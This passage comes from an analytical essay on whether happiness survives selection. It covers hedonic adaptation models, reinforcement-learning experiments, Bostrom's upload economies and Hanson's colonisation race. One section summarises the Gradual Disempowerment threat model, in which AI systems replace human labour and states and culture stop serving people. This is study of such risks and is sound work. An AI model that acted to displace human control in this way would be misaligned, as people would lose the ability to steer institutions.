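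If she finds 900 units after a month of 500s, she has a wonderful day. If she finds 880 the next day, she is disappointed, though the week before it would have delighted her. This is hedonic adaptation, or habituation, the tendency of feelings to return towards their usual level after circumstances change. Many writers call it the hedonic treadmill. In the example with ten levels, the scale has moved from 450–550 to 850–950. If it had not moved, every plan in the rich valley would have felt perfect, and she could not have told good plans from poor ones.

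In this version of the model, only fresh luck makes her happy or unhappy, so her average happiness stays the same however much she gathers. Rayo and Becker point out that in many languages the word for happiness is closely linked to luck or fortune. They also consider conditions that depend on more than the day before, in which case the standard is a weighted average of past yields and she gets used to a change more slowly.

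Comparison with other people follows from the same reasoning. If a drought has struck the whole region, the forager cannot tell from her own 300 units whether she planned badly or the weather was bad. If her neighbours averaged 250, she probably did well, and if they averaged 400, she probably didn't. A feeling based on the difference between her yield and theirs reflects her own choices rather than the drought. Firms do something similar when they base a bonus on an employee's performance relative to colleagues.

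When a person's own luck also lasts, the model combines the two standards. She is happy if her yield is higher than

her last yield + her neighbours' present average − her neighbours' last average

Suppose that she and her neighbours each have 500, and that theirs then rises to 600 while hers stays the same. The standard becomes 500 + 600 − 500, or 600, so she feels poor. If nothing changes in the next period, the standard falls to 500 + 600 − 600, or 500, and she has got used to having less than her neighbours. A neighbour who has always been rich should therefore bother her less than one who has just overtaken her.

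This also affects how we read data on income. Rayo and Becker consider a standard that is a weighted sum of one's own past income, other people's present income and other people's past income. Suppose the first has a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.9. If everyone's income rose permanently by one unit, these two terms would raise the standard by 1.5, more than income itself, and everyone would become less happy unless other people's past income had a weight of −0.5 or lower. So if people both get used to their own income and care greatly about their relative position, they probably also get used to other people's success.

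Rayo and Becker's model describes what selection would produce among hunter-gatherers given enough time, not how it would get there, and its conclusions apply to us only if we have kept those traits. Rayo and Becker set out to explain habits and comparisons that psychologists had already recorded, so matching those findings supports the model less than a successful prediction would. The model also implies that other people's past income affects happiness, which is less obvious and so perhaps a better test. If the model is roughly right, though, giving everyone a thousand times as many resources would not by itself raise average happiness for long.

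### Why people expect more happiness than they get

People might not try so hard to get things if they always knew they would get used to them. People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, mainly because of the weather, but according to a study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, Californians are no happier than anyone else. Robson and Samuelson explain this by distinguishing decision utility, which determines what someone chooses, from experienced utility, which is what she feels afterwards. They think selection could favour a difference between the two.

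Suppose someone's fitness depends on her total from two years, each of which should bring 50 units if she chooses well. At her first choice, she imagines that a total above 100 will make her happy. The first year goes well and brings 70. The best standard for guiding her in the second year is now 120, the 70 she already has plus the 50 she can still expect. If the second year brings 45, she is disappointed because her total of 115 is below the new standard, even though it is more than she thought would make her happy.

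Moving the standard helps her choose well in the second year because it puts the steep part of the scale where her choices will now make a difference. She stays motivated in the first year because she doesn't know the standard will move. If she had known, her first choice might have suffered. In the simplest case, she would have an even chance of being happy in the second year whatever she did in the first, so she would have no reason to choose carefully in the first.

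The effect can also distort a choice without removing the motive. Suppose she can invest any amount x from 0 to 1, losing x² in the first year and gaining 2x in the second. If the early loss carries over in full, she loses another x² later, so her total is 2x − 2x², which is highest when x is ½. If she takes her first-year feelings at face value, she invests ½ and ends up with ½, but if she foresees that her standard will adjust to the early loss, she ignores that loss, invests 1 and ends up with nothing.

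Robson and Samuelson therefore reject the common advice to base decisions on how we will really feel, at least if the aim is fitness. They accept that nobody has a duty to maximise fitness, but they also see little reason to treat either kind of utility as the true measure of someone's well-being.

Will Wilkinson goes further in Cato Unbound's *The Artificiality of Happiness*. He thinks selection doesn't need to give us the pleasure, as long as we keep believing it is coming. His example is people who expect a large family to be deeply rewarding, even if parents get no happier after the first child. But people can learn, which is a difficulty for explanations like these. We might expect someone who has moved house five times to notice that it never made as much difference as she hoped. These explanations work only if people don't learn this, or if they keep making the same choices anyway.

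### Whether discontent helps a learner

Rayo and Becker's forager already knows how much each plan is likely to yield. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether habituation and comparison would also help an agent that had to learn this. They simulated reinforcement learning on a 7-by-7 grid divided by walls. One square held food, worth 1 point for each step the agent spent there. Two squares held poison, worth −1, and two were sinkholes that the agent could hardly escape. The other squares were worth nothing.

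The agent kept an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from making each move in each square, and it usually made the move with the highest estimate. It learned from a reward that could differ from the points it had scored:

reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the number of points scored on that step. The second term measures whether the step went better than the agent expected. The third compares it with a fixed aspiration level, ρ, which the designer chooses. The researchers searched a large range of weights and aspiration levels for the ones that earned the most points. The table gives the average points of the best agent of each kind.

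| Setting | Points only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each visit to the food (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| As in the second row, on a grid of 13 by 13 (12,500 steps) | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

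Comparison made a large difference in all four settings. To explain why, Dubey and colleagues put their agents in a corridor of four squares with food at the far end. An agent that learned only from points valued the first two squares equally, at zero, so it wandered back and forth. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 received −0.95 in each empty square. It soon rated visited squares below unvisited ones and kept moving until it found the food, where it received 0.05 and stayed.

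Discontent also helped when the food moved. After enough visits, the agent that learned only from points valued the food square at up to 100, and it took a very long time to lower this estimate once the food had gone. The agent with an aspiration level valued the square at no more than about 5 and moved on faster. When the agent had expectations as well, its estimate settled at about 1, and it moved on faster still.

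Dubey and colleagues then treated the agent's reward at each moment as its happiness, which they admit is a very simple definition. By that measure, the agents that scored the most points tended to be moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be content in an empty square and would probably never find the food, and very high aspirations were no better. On the larger grid, even the agent with the best fixed aspiration level sometimes began to avoid the food, because finding it meant starting again from squares it had come to dislike. In a simpler version of that grid, lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through raised the score from 132 to 145.

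The simulations are good evidence that comparison can speed up learning in agents of this kind. They are weaker evidence on whether a mind must feel dissatisfied to learn well. The agents had no map of the grid, and they lacked curiosity, which other designers have used to make agents explore. As with the reward signals discussed earlier, a negative number in a program is not in itself an unpleasant feeling.

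### Whether people really stay on the treadmill

*Hedonic Capital* describes a tendency for human wellbeing to return towards its average, as people recover from misfortunes and get used to good fortune. A famous 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, which compared lottery winners with people who had become paralysed, drew much attention to this idea. But partial adaptation still leaves a lasting change in wellbeing, as it would if winning the lottery left someone slightly happier for the rest of her life.

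Adaptation is also difficult to measure. Suppose a woman rates her happiness at 7 out of 10 before a promotion, 9 just after it and 7 again two years later. She may feel as she did before the promotion, which is adaptation in the sense that matters here. Or she may still feel better than she did then, but now compare herself with happier people when deciding what counts as a 7.

The evidence on income supports the hedonic treadmill less strongly than people once thought. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that everyday happiness in the United States stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth used phones to ask people how they felt at that moment, and found no such limit. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data with Barbara Mellers. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) found that happiness levelled off only among the least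 happy fifth or so of people, at around $100,000. It kept rising among happier people, and rose fastest among the happiest.

These results count against the simple claim, which Anissimov and Mijic relied on, that money stops making people happier beyond a certain point. They are less of a problem for Rayo and Becker, because the results compare people living in the same country at the same time. Someone on $400,000 may be happier because she has more than other people, and raising everyone's income would not give her that advantage. The results also don't show that money caused the happiness, since cheerful people may find it easier to earn more.

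Even if money does cause the difference, happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of happiness. Multiplying income by a million takes only about twenty doublings. We can't know from surveys whether the pattern would hold that far, but if it did, even very rapid growth in resources would bring much slower growth in happiness.

Changes over time are a more direct test of whether general prosperity helps. Ruut Veenhoven, a sociologist who directs the World Database of Happiness, argued in the same exchange as Wilkinson that average happiness had risen over the previous thirty years in the United States and the European Union. If he is right, a whole society can become happier, which would not happen if happiness depended only on what people are used to and how they compare with others. He defines happiness as how people evaluate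 their lives as a whole, though he thinks feelings largely determine that evaluation.

### Whether happiness shows that life suits us

In Cato Unbound's *Happiness as a Signal of Good Fit with Human Nature*, Veenhoven also gives a more hopeful account of what happiness is for, arguing that feelings signal whether an animal is "in the right pond". Animals tend to feel good in surroundings that suit their abilities and needs, and bad in those that don't. He grants Wilkinson's point that nature has no incentive to keep us happy, but thinks feelings must still guide us towards places where we can live and behaviour that keeps us healthy. A happy population would therefore probably be thriving. He thinks modern Western societies do well by this test because they meet basic needs better than ever and offer plenty of challenge and variety.

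Wilkinson doubts that we can learn this much from happiness. He suggests that birth rates might be a better guide to how well a society fits our evolved nature, and in many of the happiest countries they are too low to replace the population. He compares happiness to a bodybuilder's physique, which depends on the body's ability to grow muscle but is not what that ability evolved for. Air conditioning makes us comfortable whether or not it gives us longer lives or bigger families. People might avoid the treadmill by inventing a steady supply of new pleasures, or by learning which pleasures last longest.

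Birth rates do not refute Veenhoven if by a good fit he means that a society meets people's needs. A couple with one child, good health and work they enjoy may have everything that human nature leads them to want, even if their genes are becoming less common. The hedonic treadmill is a greater problem for him. If feelings constantly readjust to whatever people are used to, they mostly reflect whether things have become better or worse than expected, just as a cool room feels warm to a hand taken out of cold water. His argument needs at least some feelings that don't readjust much. Severe hunger and pain seem to cause such feelings, since a person may remain miserable through years of either. So happiness could be a fairly good sign that a society has removed the worst hardships, but not that it is otherwise a good fit.

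Wilkinson's bodybuilder example gives, in one respect, more reason for optimism about the far future. If people can already get more happiness out of human nature than selection alone would have given them, better knowledge of the brain might let them get much more. But the example also shows that happiness could stop indicating health, safety or anything else it used to indicate.

### Whether pain has to outweigh pleasure

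It seems much easier to make a life terrible than to make one wonderful. An hour of torture can be worse than almost any hour of pleasure is good, and people tire of pleasures more readily than they get used to severe pain. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues in *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020) that this difference may result from how we evolved rather than from the nature of pleasure and pain.

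Selection could have removed easy ways to feel intense pleasure while leaving easy ways to feel intense pain, because animals look for pleasure and avoid pain. Suppose that some of our ancestors had felt bliss whenever they stared at a certain kind of moss. Those who stared at it all day would have neglected their food and their children. People who found the moss dull would have left more descendants, and eventually nobody would have enjoyed it. If another kind of moss had caused agony, everyone would have stayed away from it, so the tendency to feel that agony would have done little harm to anyone's fitness and might have remained. Opiates are an exception because they give intense pleasure easily, but they fit this explanation, since strong forms of them are too recent for selection to have had much effect.

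Fear and pain may have evolved to be more intense than pleasure partly because escaping a predator mattered more than getting any one meal. A leopard can end an animal's chances of having young within a minute, and no single meal can improve those chances nearly as much.

None of this shows that pain outweighs pleasure in most lives, because an evolutionary explanation of why feelings change with circumstances does not establish how good they are on average. In Rayo and Becker's model, a good forager is at each end of the happiness scale about half the time. But as with the utility scores discussed earlier, shifting the whole scale would not change her choices, so the scale could run from agony to mild relief or from contentment to bliss.

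If the imbalance is only a result of selection, someone who could design or edit minds directly might be able to remove it. Sotala, for example, suggests a mind that feels mildly good when starving and very good when fed. We can check a simple version of this idea in Dubey and colleagues' corridor, where the agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 explored well because visited squares came to look worse than unvisited ones. A designer could remove the aspiration level and instead raise all the agent's starting estimates by ρ/(1 − γ), where ρ is the aspiration level and γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. With γ at 0.99, every estimate starts at 95 instead of 0. Under their learning rule, every estimate then stays exactly 95 higher than it would have been, so the agent ranks its moves in the same order and behaves the same way. But an empty square now gives it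 0 instead of −0.95, and the food gives it 1 instead of 0.05.

When the aspiration level is fixed, comparison is equivalent to raising the starting estimates by exactly this amount, so a learner like this one doesn't need negative rewards. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic starting estimates, and that may be true of the estimates they tried.

It is less clear that a brain could do without pain. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, which suggests that we need some kind of warning but not that the warning has to hurt. A drop from bliss to contentment might be enough to make someone take her hand off a hot stove. But it might also be too easy to ignore, and then minds without real pain could be at a disadvantage when competing with minds that had it. A designer free of the limits that selection placed on pleasure could also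 make pain worse than anything an animal has ever felt.

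## How selection could remove happiness

Animals evolved feelings because feelings changed what they did. Selection could remove feelings if something else guided behaviour using fewer resources, or if the behaviour stopped being an advantage. Bostrom describes two ways this might happen once uploads exist. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that this outcome is the default or that it isn't.

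### Minds without consciousness, and work without fun

In the first scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules, so that one person's arithmetic can work with another person's memory. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which puts pressure on everyone to standardise. Uploads begin to outsource what they used to do themselves. One hires an arithmetic module for her accounts, then a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans her goals and runs her personal life. Other uploads prefer to do their own thinking, and Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. These uploads enjoy doing the work themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

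The economy may eventually consist of modules and vast colonies of modules, some of them far more intelligent than anything alive today, and perhaps none of them would feel anything. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society. He objects to it because its wealth would benefit no one, not because it would run on silicon, since he thinks a conscious machine's welfare would matter as much as ours.

It is hard to say at what point in this scenario consciousness would disappear. People already leave arithmetic to calculators without becoming any less conscious. The scenario requires that no competitive combination of modules is conscious, and we don't know what consciousness requires. It also requires that minds still work efficiently when split into modules. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, in which case the most productive unit could be about as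 complex as a human mind.

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms employ people instead of buying each task on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, such as those of finding suppliers and agreeing on prices. Similar costs might keep modules together in one mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no reason to be confident of it, because human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy their parts or exchange them with other brains.

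In the second scenario, consciousness survives, but the activities that people enjoy for their own sake become rare or disappear. We like jokes, games, dancing, friendship and good food because these tastes helped our ancestors. Perhaps selection will in future favour endless drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Workers who never stopped would then replace those who took evenings off. This scenario does not depend on any theory of consciousness, because these activities could disappear while minds stayed intact. But it leaves open how the work would feel, since a worker who did nothing else might still love it.

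### Why the last two centuries may mislead us

Recent history, in which billions of people have become richer, makes both scenarios seem far-fetched. Bostrom replies that we live in an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which our inherited dispositions have not caught up with our conditions. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and welfare programmes would keep any additional children alive.

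If technology and society stayed exactly as they are, he thinks people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong aversion to birth control, unless cultural change favoured large families first. He cites a twin study in which university-educated women had 35 per cent lower fitness than women with less than seven years of education, and Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher fitness than women of other religions. Selection can act on differences like these, but they may not last long enough to have much effect. Italy and Spain, both traditionally Catholic, now have some of the lowest birth rates in Europe.

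Human biology also slows population growth. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes around fifteen years to mature. A copy of an adult upload is already an adult, so a population of uploads might double in days.

Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Suppose an upload costs £10 a day to run and earns £100. Whoever makes a copy gains £90 a day, so people will make more copies. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and pushes wages down, and copying stops being profitable only when an upload earns about £10. Malthus made the same argument about humans, who take far longer to reproduce. A welfare programme that allowed unlimited copying could not prevent this fall in income, because a single upload that doubled every week would become about 4.5 quadrillion uploads within a year, all of them entitled to support.

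Settling other planets would not help for long. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while unconstrained copying is exponential. After t years, the settled region is a sphere with a radius of t light years. If resources are spread evenly through space, their total is proportional to t³, so they grow at a yearly rate of

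3/t

If resources grow with the cube of time, their growth rate after t years is 3/t, which is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. If the population grows at a constant rate r, resources per head start to fall after 3/r years. This takes 300 years if the population grows by 1 per cent a year, and a little over four if it doubles every year. Between year 100 and year 200, resources would become 8 times as large and the doubling population about 10³⁰ times as large. Better technology could get more out of the same matter, but it would have to improve exponentially for ever to keep up.

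Low incomes matter because they leave nothing to spare, even though they do not by themselves make anyone unhappy. An upload that earns exactly what it costs to run cannot spend an hour a day on music unless the music improves its work in the other 23 hours enough to make up for the lost earnings.

Much of this is a forecast about things nobody has built yet. We don't know what an upload would cost to run, whether it could legally copy itself freely, or how many uploads would want to. Bostrom thinks a few willing people would be enough, because their copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. That is very plausible if nothing stops them, so he wants worldwide coordination to prevent it.

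### Losing everything or losing a share

Suppose that enjoying life does slow growth a little. Eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and keep doing things for their own sake, start with 99 units of resources. Rivals who care only about growth start with 1. The eudaemonic agents' resources grow at a continuous rate of 1 per cent a year and the rivals' at 1.5 per cent, so after t years the eudaemonic agents have 99e^(0.01t) units and the rivals have e^(0.015t). The rivals' holdings divided by the eudaemonic agents' holdings are

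e^(0.005t) / 99

This equals 1 when 0.005t is the natural logarithm of 99, which is after about 919 years.

| Year | Eudaemonic agents' units | Rivals' units | Rivals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 500 | 14,700 | 1,800 | 11% |
| 919 | 970,000 | 970,000 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 324 million | 5.9 billion | 95% |
| 2,000 | 48 billion | 10.7 trillion | 99.6% |

In this scenario, no agent takes wealth from another. After 2,000 years the eudaemonic agents are about 485 million times richer than when they started, but their rivals hold nearly all the wealth. The rivals have outcompeted them only in that sense, and not in Bostrom's other sense, in which the eudaemonic agents would lose everything and die out.

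The first kind of defeat can lead to the second when there is no more room to grow. Suppose the two groups can reach only about a trillion units between them. They would own all of it after about 1,840 years. By then the original shares would have reversed, and the eudaemonic agents would hold 1 per cent. After that, either group could grow only by taking from the other. If property rights hold, the eudaemonic agents keep almost 10 billion units indefinitely. Bostrom doubts we can count on this, because immensely powerful rivals could seize the property or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour.

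The eudaemonic agents in year 2,000 would probably not see themselves as victims of a disaster, since they would be unimaginably rich by their ancestors' standards. Bostrom calls it a disaster because the other 99.6 per cent of resources could have been put to better use, but this assumes those resources would have been available without the rivals. He allows that rivals such as property-owning robots that feel nothing could do eudaemonic agents more good than harm if they increased total resources enough.

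The example also depends heavily on the half-point difference between the growth rates. If enjoyment slowed growth by only a twentieth of a percentage point, the joyless rivals would need about 9,190 years to reach half. If happy agents grew slightly faster, the rivals would never catch up. Nobody has measured this difference for uploads.

### Whether happiness could pay for itself

Much apparently useless behaviour has survived selection. People danced and joked in the Pleistocene, long before contraception, so we can't explain this behaviour by saying that selection hasn't caught up with modern conditions. One explanation is costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit peacock can bear, so peahens benefit from being attracted to it. If wit and music show that someone is healthy, clever or rich, advanced beings might keep them for the same reason.

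Bostrom finds this possible but doubts that we should rely on it. Many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Uploads might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities, just as a bank judges a customer's wealth by her accounts rather than her watch. And some costly signals are wasteful. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying wealth. Signals in the future might be more like this than like enjoyable displays such as concerts.

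Cheerfulness may have begun partly as a signal. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, suggests that people who seemed to be flourishing became more popular, so selection made us more cheerful than was strictly efficient. If so, the future of joy depends on whether cheerfulness keeps working as a signal. A smile is informative partly because most people find it hard to stay cheerful when things are going badly. An upload that could set its own mood could stay cheerful regardless, so its cheerfulness might no longer be informative.

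If uploads have owners, the owners would control the uploads' moods. Owners who wanted the highest return would choose whichever mood produced the most work, whatever the uploads' circumstances. Bostrom therefore thinks it a mistake to predict how uploads would feel by asking how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again.

Surveys are slightly encouraging. People around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and report pleasant feelings more often than unpleasant ones. Moderate happiness may have been useful in most times and places, and might remain so. But Bostrom points out that what suited hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not suit edited minds in virtual offices. Joyful workers might waste energy or have creative ideas that their employers don't want. Bostrom does not claim to know whether the most productive state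 for most jobs would be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes or joyful eagerness. If it is joyful eagerness, the uploads might live in something close to paradise, with virtual mountaintop palaces that cost very little.

The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of uploads, he expects employers to make huge numbers of copies of a few very productive people. He thinks these copies would mostly be content, partly because happier workers tend to be more productive. Copying a cheerful worker would copy her good mood too. This argument is fairly strong for the earliest uploads, whose minds nobody would yet know how to edit. It is weaker for later ones, because their good mood would last only until someone found a different mood that made them more productive.

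If shifting the whole scale of happiness upward would not change behaviour, as in Rayo and Becker's model, an owner would lose nothing by making her workers happy, and even a slight concern for them would be enough to make her do it. But if mood affects the work, as it would if happy minds used more energy, kind owners would be at a competitive disadvantage. An experiment on uploads could show which is true, though it would raise ethical problems.

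### Whether competition also produces friendship and play

*Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, is a well-known account of how competition can destroy everything people value. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk given in reply to such fears, points out that severe competition under Malthusian conditions produced humans, who love their friends. It argues that affection helps animals cooperate, play and curiosity help them explore, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Many mammals have similar drives, which suggests that they are not peculiar to humans.

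Competition has not made all life alike. Many species of plankton coexist, even though the ocean they live in is nearly uniform. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in ways to beat it, and its advantage shrinks. An animal also has limited energy, so it can't be best at everything. A world of competing artificial minds might therefore contain many ways of life, some of them perhaps enjoyable.

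The talk lists the conditions that made our cooperative values useful. The parties had roughly equal power, met repeatedly, remembered who had cheated, and could not calculate the consequences of every possible betrayal. They relied instead on rules such as "do not steal", and came to care about the rules. Advanced minds might be able to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, or read each other's thoughts so well that nobody could cheat. They could still cooperate, but perhaps without loyalty, as two banks can when they settle a transaction.

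The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, interviewed in ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, doubts that our origins tell us much about where further competition would lead. A medium-sized fish may be glad that small fish gave rise to it, but it has no reason to help create the big fish that will eat it. He also thinks that liberal societies' success over a couple of centuries is a short record for predicting the result of extreme competition. He thinks whatever is best at gaining power will probably be neutral about joy, beauty and love. Firms give holidays that keep their employees productive, and they would give none to digital workers that needed no rest.

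Carlsmith's argument shows only that we can't assume joy will survive. Holidays disappear in his example because the workers no longer need them. If play is the most efficient way to make a mind explore, competition would preserve play. But discontent can also make an agent explore, as in Dubey and colleagues' simulations, so exploration may not require pleasure.

### Whether consciousness comes with intelligence

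Bostrom's first scenario could not happen if every sufficiently capable mind had to be conscious. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on future suffering, Tomasik thinks it moderately likely that intelligent civilisations generally become conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved more than once among animals on Earth, and it seems useful for planning, handling mental images and modelling oneself. He admits he may lack the imagination to conceive of intelligence without it.

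Yudkowsky and Soares guess the opposite. Bostrom also thinks that a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit utility function than with pleasure and pain. He also thinks uploads might lose their human form through one profitable modification after another. Nobody has a test that could settle whether a machine has feelings, since a machine that claimed or denied them might have learned to do so from people.

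Carlsmith notes that the winners of an extreme competition would at least need to be very intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and understand the universe. If such intelligence brings consciousness, the winners would experience their victory, which would rule out an uninhabited society. The second scenario would still be possible, and the experience could be much worse than boredom.

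### Whether efficient minds might suffer

Bostrom imagines a runner on a steep treadmill, heart pounding, whose next break will come at death, in a little over 49 years. He says only that we can't rule out working uploads feeling like this. An owner interested only in returns would choose terror for them if that turned out to be the most productive mood.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as one that could bring severe suffering on a scale vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. This could happen even if most people were not miserable. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of these suffered terribly, the average happiness of all the minds could still be very high, but 10¹⁹ minds would be suffering, tens of millions of times the number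 of people who have ever lived.

They distinguish this from a world in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and from the still worse case in which they outnumber happy ones over the whole of history. The differences affect what people would accept. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept a bad millennium if it led to a very long and happy future, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not.

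Tomasik's argument depends more on scale than on what kind of workers a civilisation uses. Living things on a planet capture a tiny fraction of their star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds and programs, so suffering would increase unless it was extremely rare among them. He thinks even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need scientists, engineers and robots that might be sentient, and it could have reason to experiment on creatures that feel pain.

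Suffering would spread in this way only if pain were useful, or at least too small a disadvantage for anyone to remove. A designer who cared might manage without pain, as in the corridor example, but competition alone would not ensure this, because it does not favour a content worker over an equally productive one in agony. The belief that consciousness comes with intelligence is also less comforting here. If true, it makes an unfeeling economy less likely, but it also makes a suffering one more likely.

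### Economies and states that no longer need people

A similar process could begin without uploads or any change in human nature. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they could not function without human participation. If AI replaces people in most of their roles, selection among companies and governments may begin to favour those that spend less on human needs.

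In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If machines do that work instead, people lose those wages. A company that requires people to check every decision may lose to one that does not. The effects could start early, because employers and students have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over.

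Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to a rentier state, which gets its income from something like oil and so depends less on its citizens. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs after the followers had gone.

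The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment, a distinction close to Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted. In the relative case, people remain rich, perhaps richer than ever, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because machines can use the same resources more profitably. The table above could describe the relative case with "eudaemonic agents" replaced by "humans".

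Losing power is different from losing happiness, though. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that even people who could barely afford necessities might have cheap virtual entertainment and drugs that made them feel good. They might enjoy themselves a good deal, but they would have no way to make sure this continued.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper describes a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He says it includes the feedback that worsens each problem but omits the feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and changes in what people think AI is for. People may react strongly to what they expect machines to do, long before the machines can do it. Workers and voters have often changed how a technology spread, which supports his objection.

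Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but think that using one institution to control another may only move the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. This is a good reason to worry about that policy, but it doesn't show that every form of resistance would fail. Even successful resistance might not make people happier, since Jedlička expects serious social conflict.

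The pace of the change affects whether people could react in time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If people in these teams defer to the assistants' judgement and still win, important work could drift away from human values while humans are nominally doing it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that use both people and machines, finds that displacement can be gradual or sudden. The human share can shrink continuously where firms mix the two, but where some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can wipe out the all-human firms at once. A warning based on slowly falling employment would work in the first case but might come too late in the second.

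Rentier states are probably the best evidence we have about governments that don't need their citizens' labour or taxes, and their outcomes vary. Several Gulf monarchies have used oil money to give citizens generous benefits while allowing them little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. But every government so far has consisted of people, who have relatives among the citizens and need somewhere to live when they leave office.

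## Whether those who value happiness can keep pace

People can value happiness without being happy themselves. A mother who works double shifts so that her children can have an easy life may be less happy than her neighbours, but she earns more. So valuing happiness might not be a handicap in a competition for resources, even if being happy is. People who value happiness could compete as hard as anyone else and use what they win to promote happiness afterwards.

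Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He separated the workers, the values that direct their work, and the things those values favour. When parents hire a guard to watch over their children, these are the guard, the parents' values and the children. He thinks humans will not be able to compete as workers once technology is advanced enough, but human values might still compete if machines work to promote them.

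Much of the debate is about settling space. A race to settle other stars could last millions or billions of years, long enough for even a slight disadvantage to add up.

### Hanson's race between the stars

To help astronomers search for alien civilisations, Hanson (1998) tried to predict in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* how colonists would behave long after leaving their home planet. He thought that after a long enough race, the colonists at the frontier would be those who moved fastest, whatever most colonists had wanted at the start. Carl Sagan and William Newman had earlier argued that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves, leaving only peaceful ones to settle the galaxy.

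In his model, colonists send out "seeds", spacecraft that can start a colony. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star with useful material around it, builds up industry there, and launches more seeds. An unclaimed oasis goes to whoever arrives first, because nobody can enforce property rights ahead of the frontier. Colonists have different preferences and tend to pass them on. They all have the same technology, which has stopped improving.

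If seeds travel a distance x at speed v, and each colony waits s years before launching its own seeds, the frontier advances at an average speed of

x / (s + x/v)

Suppose each trip is 10 light years and seeds travel at half the speed of light, so a trip takes 20 years. Colonists who launch after 10 years at an oasis advance 10 light years every 30 years. Others spend a further 10 years at each stop enjoying themselves, so they advance the same distance every 40 years. After a million years, the first group is about 333,000 light years out and the second is 250,000. The second group has no descendants at the frontier and finds the best oases taken, even though it has lost no battles.

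Colonists can't shorten their stay indefinitely, because a young colony can't afford many seeds. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources a colony can spend on seeds at launch, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive. If G is less than 1, the line of colonies dies out. If G is more than 1, colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little further and still have enough descendants to pull ahead of everyone else. So in the long run, G is exactly 1 at the frontier. Frontier colonies are much like uploads that earn only what they cost to run, because they have another use for any resources they might have spent on pleasure.

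One use is to make seeds tougher. If one seed in a trillion survives a trip, then one in a million survives half of it, because surviving the whole trip means surviving both halves. Doubling a seed's ability to withstand dust and radiation makes the whole trip as dangerous as half of it was before, so its chance of surviving rises to one in a million. Doubling its toughness again raises the chance to one in a thousand.

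Another use of resources is to travel faster, but the energy required rises steeply near the speed of light. A probe at 99 per cent of light speed has about 4.7 times the kinetic energy of one at 90 per cent, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the energy by another 3.5. Colonists might use up much of a solar system to gain a tiny lead.

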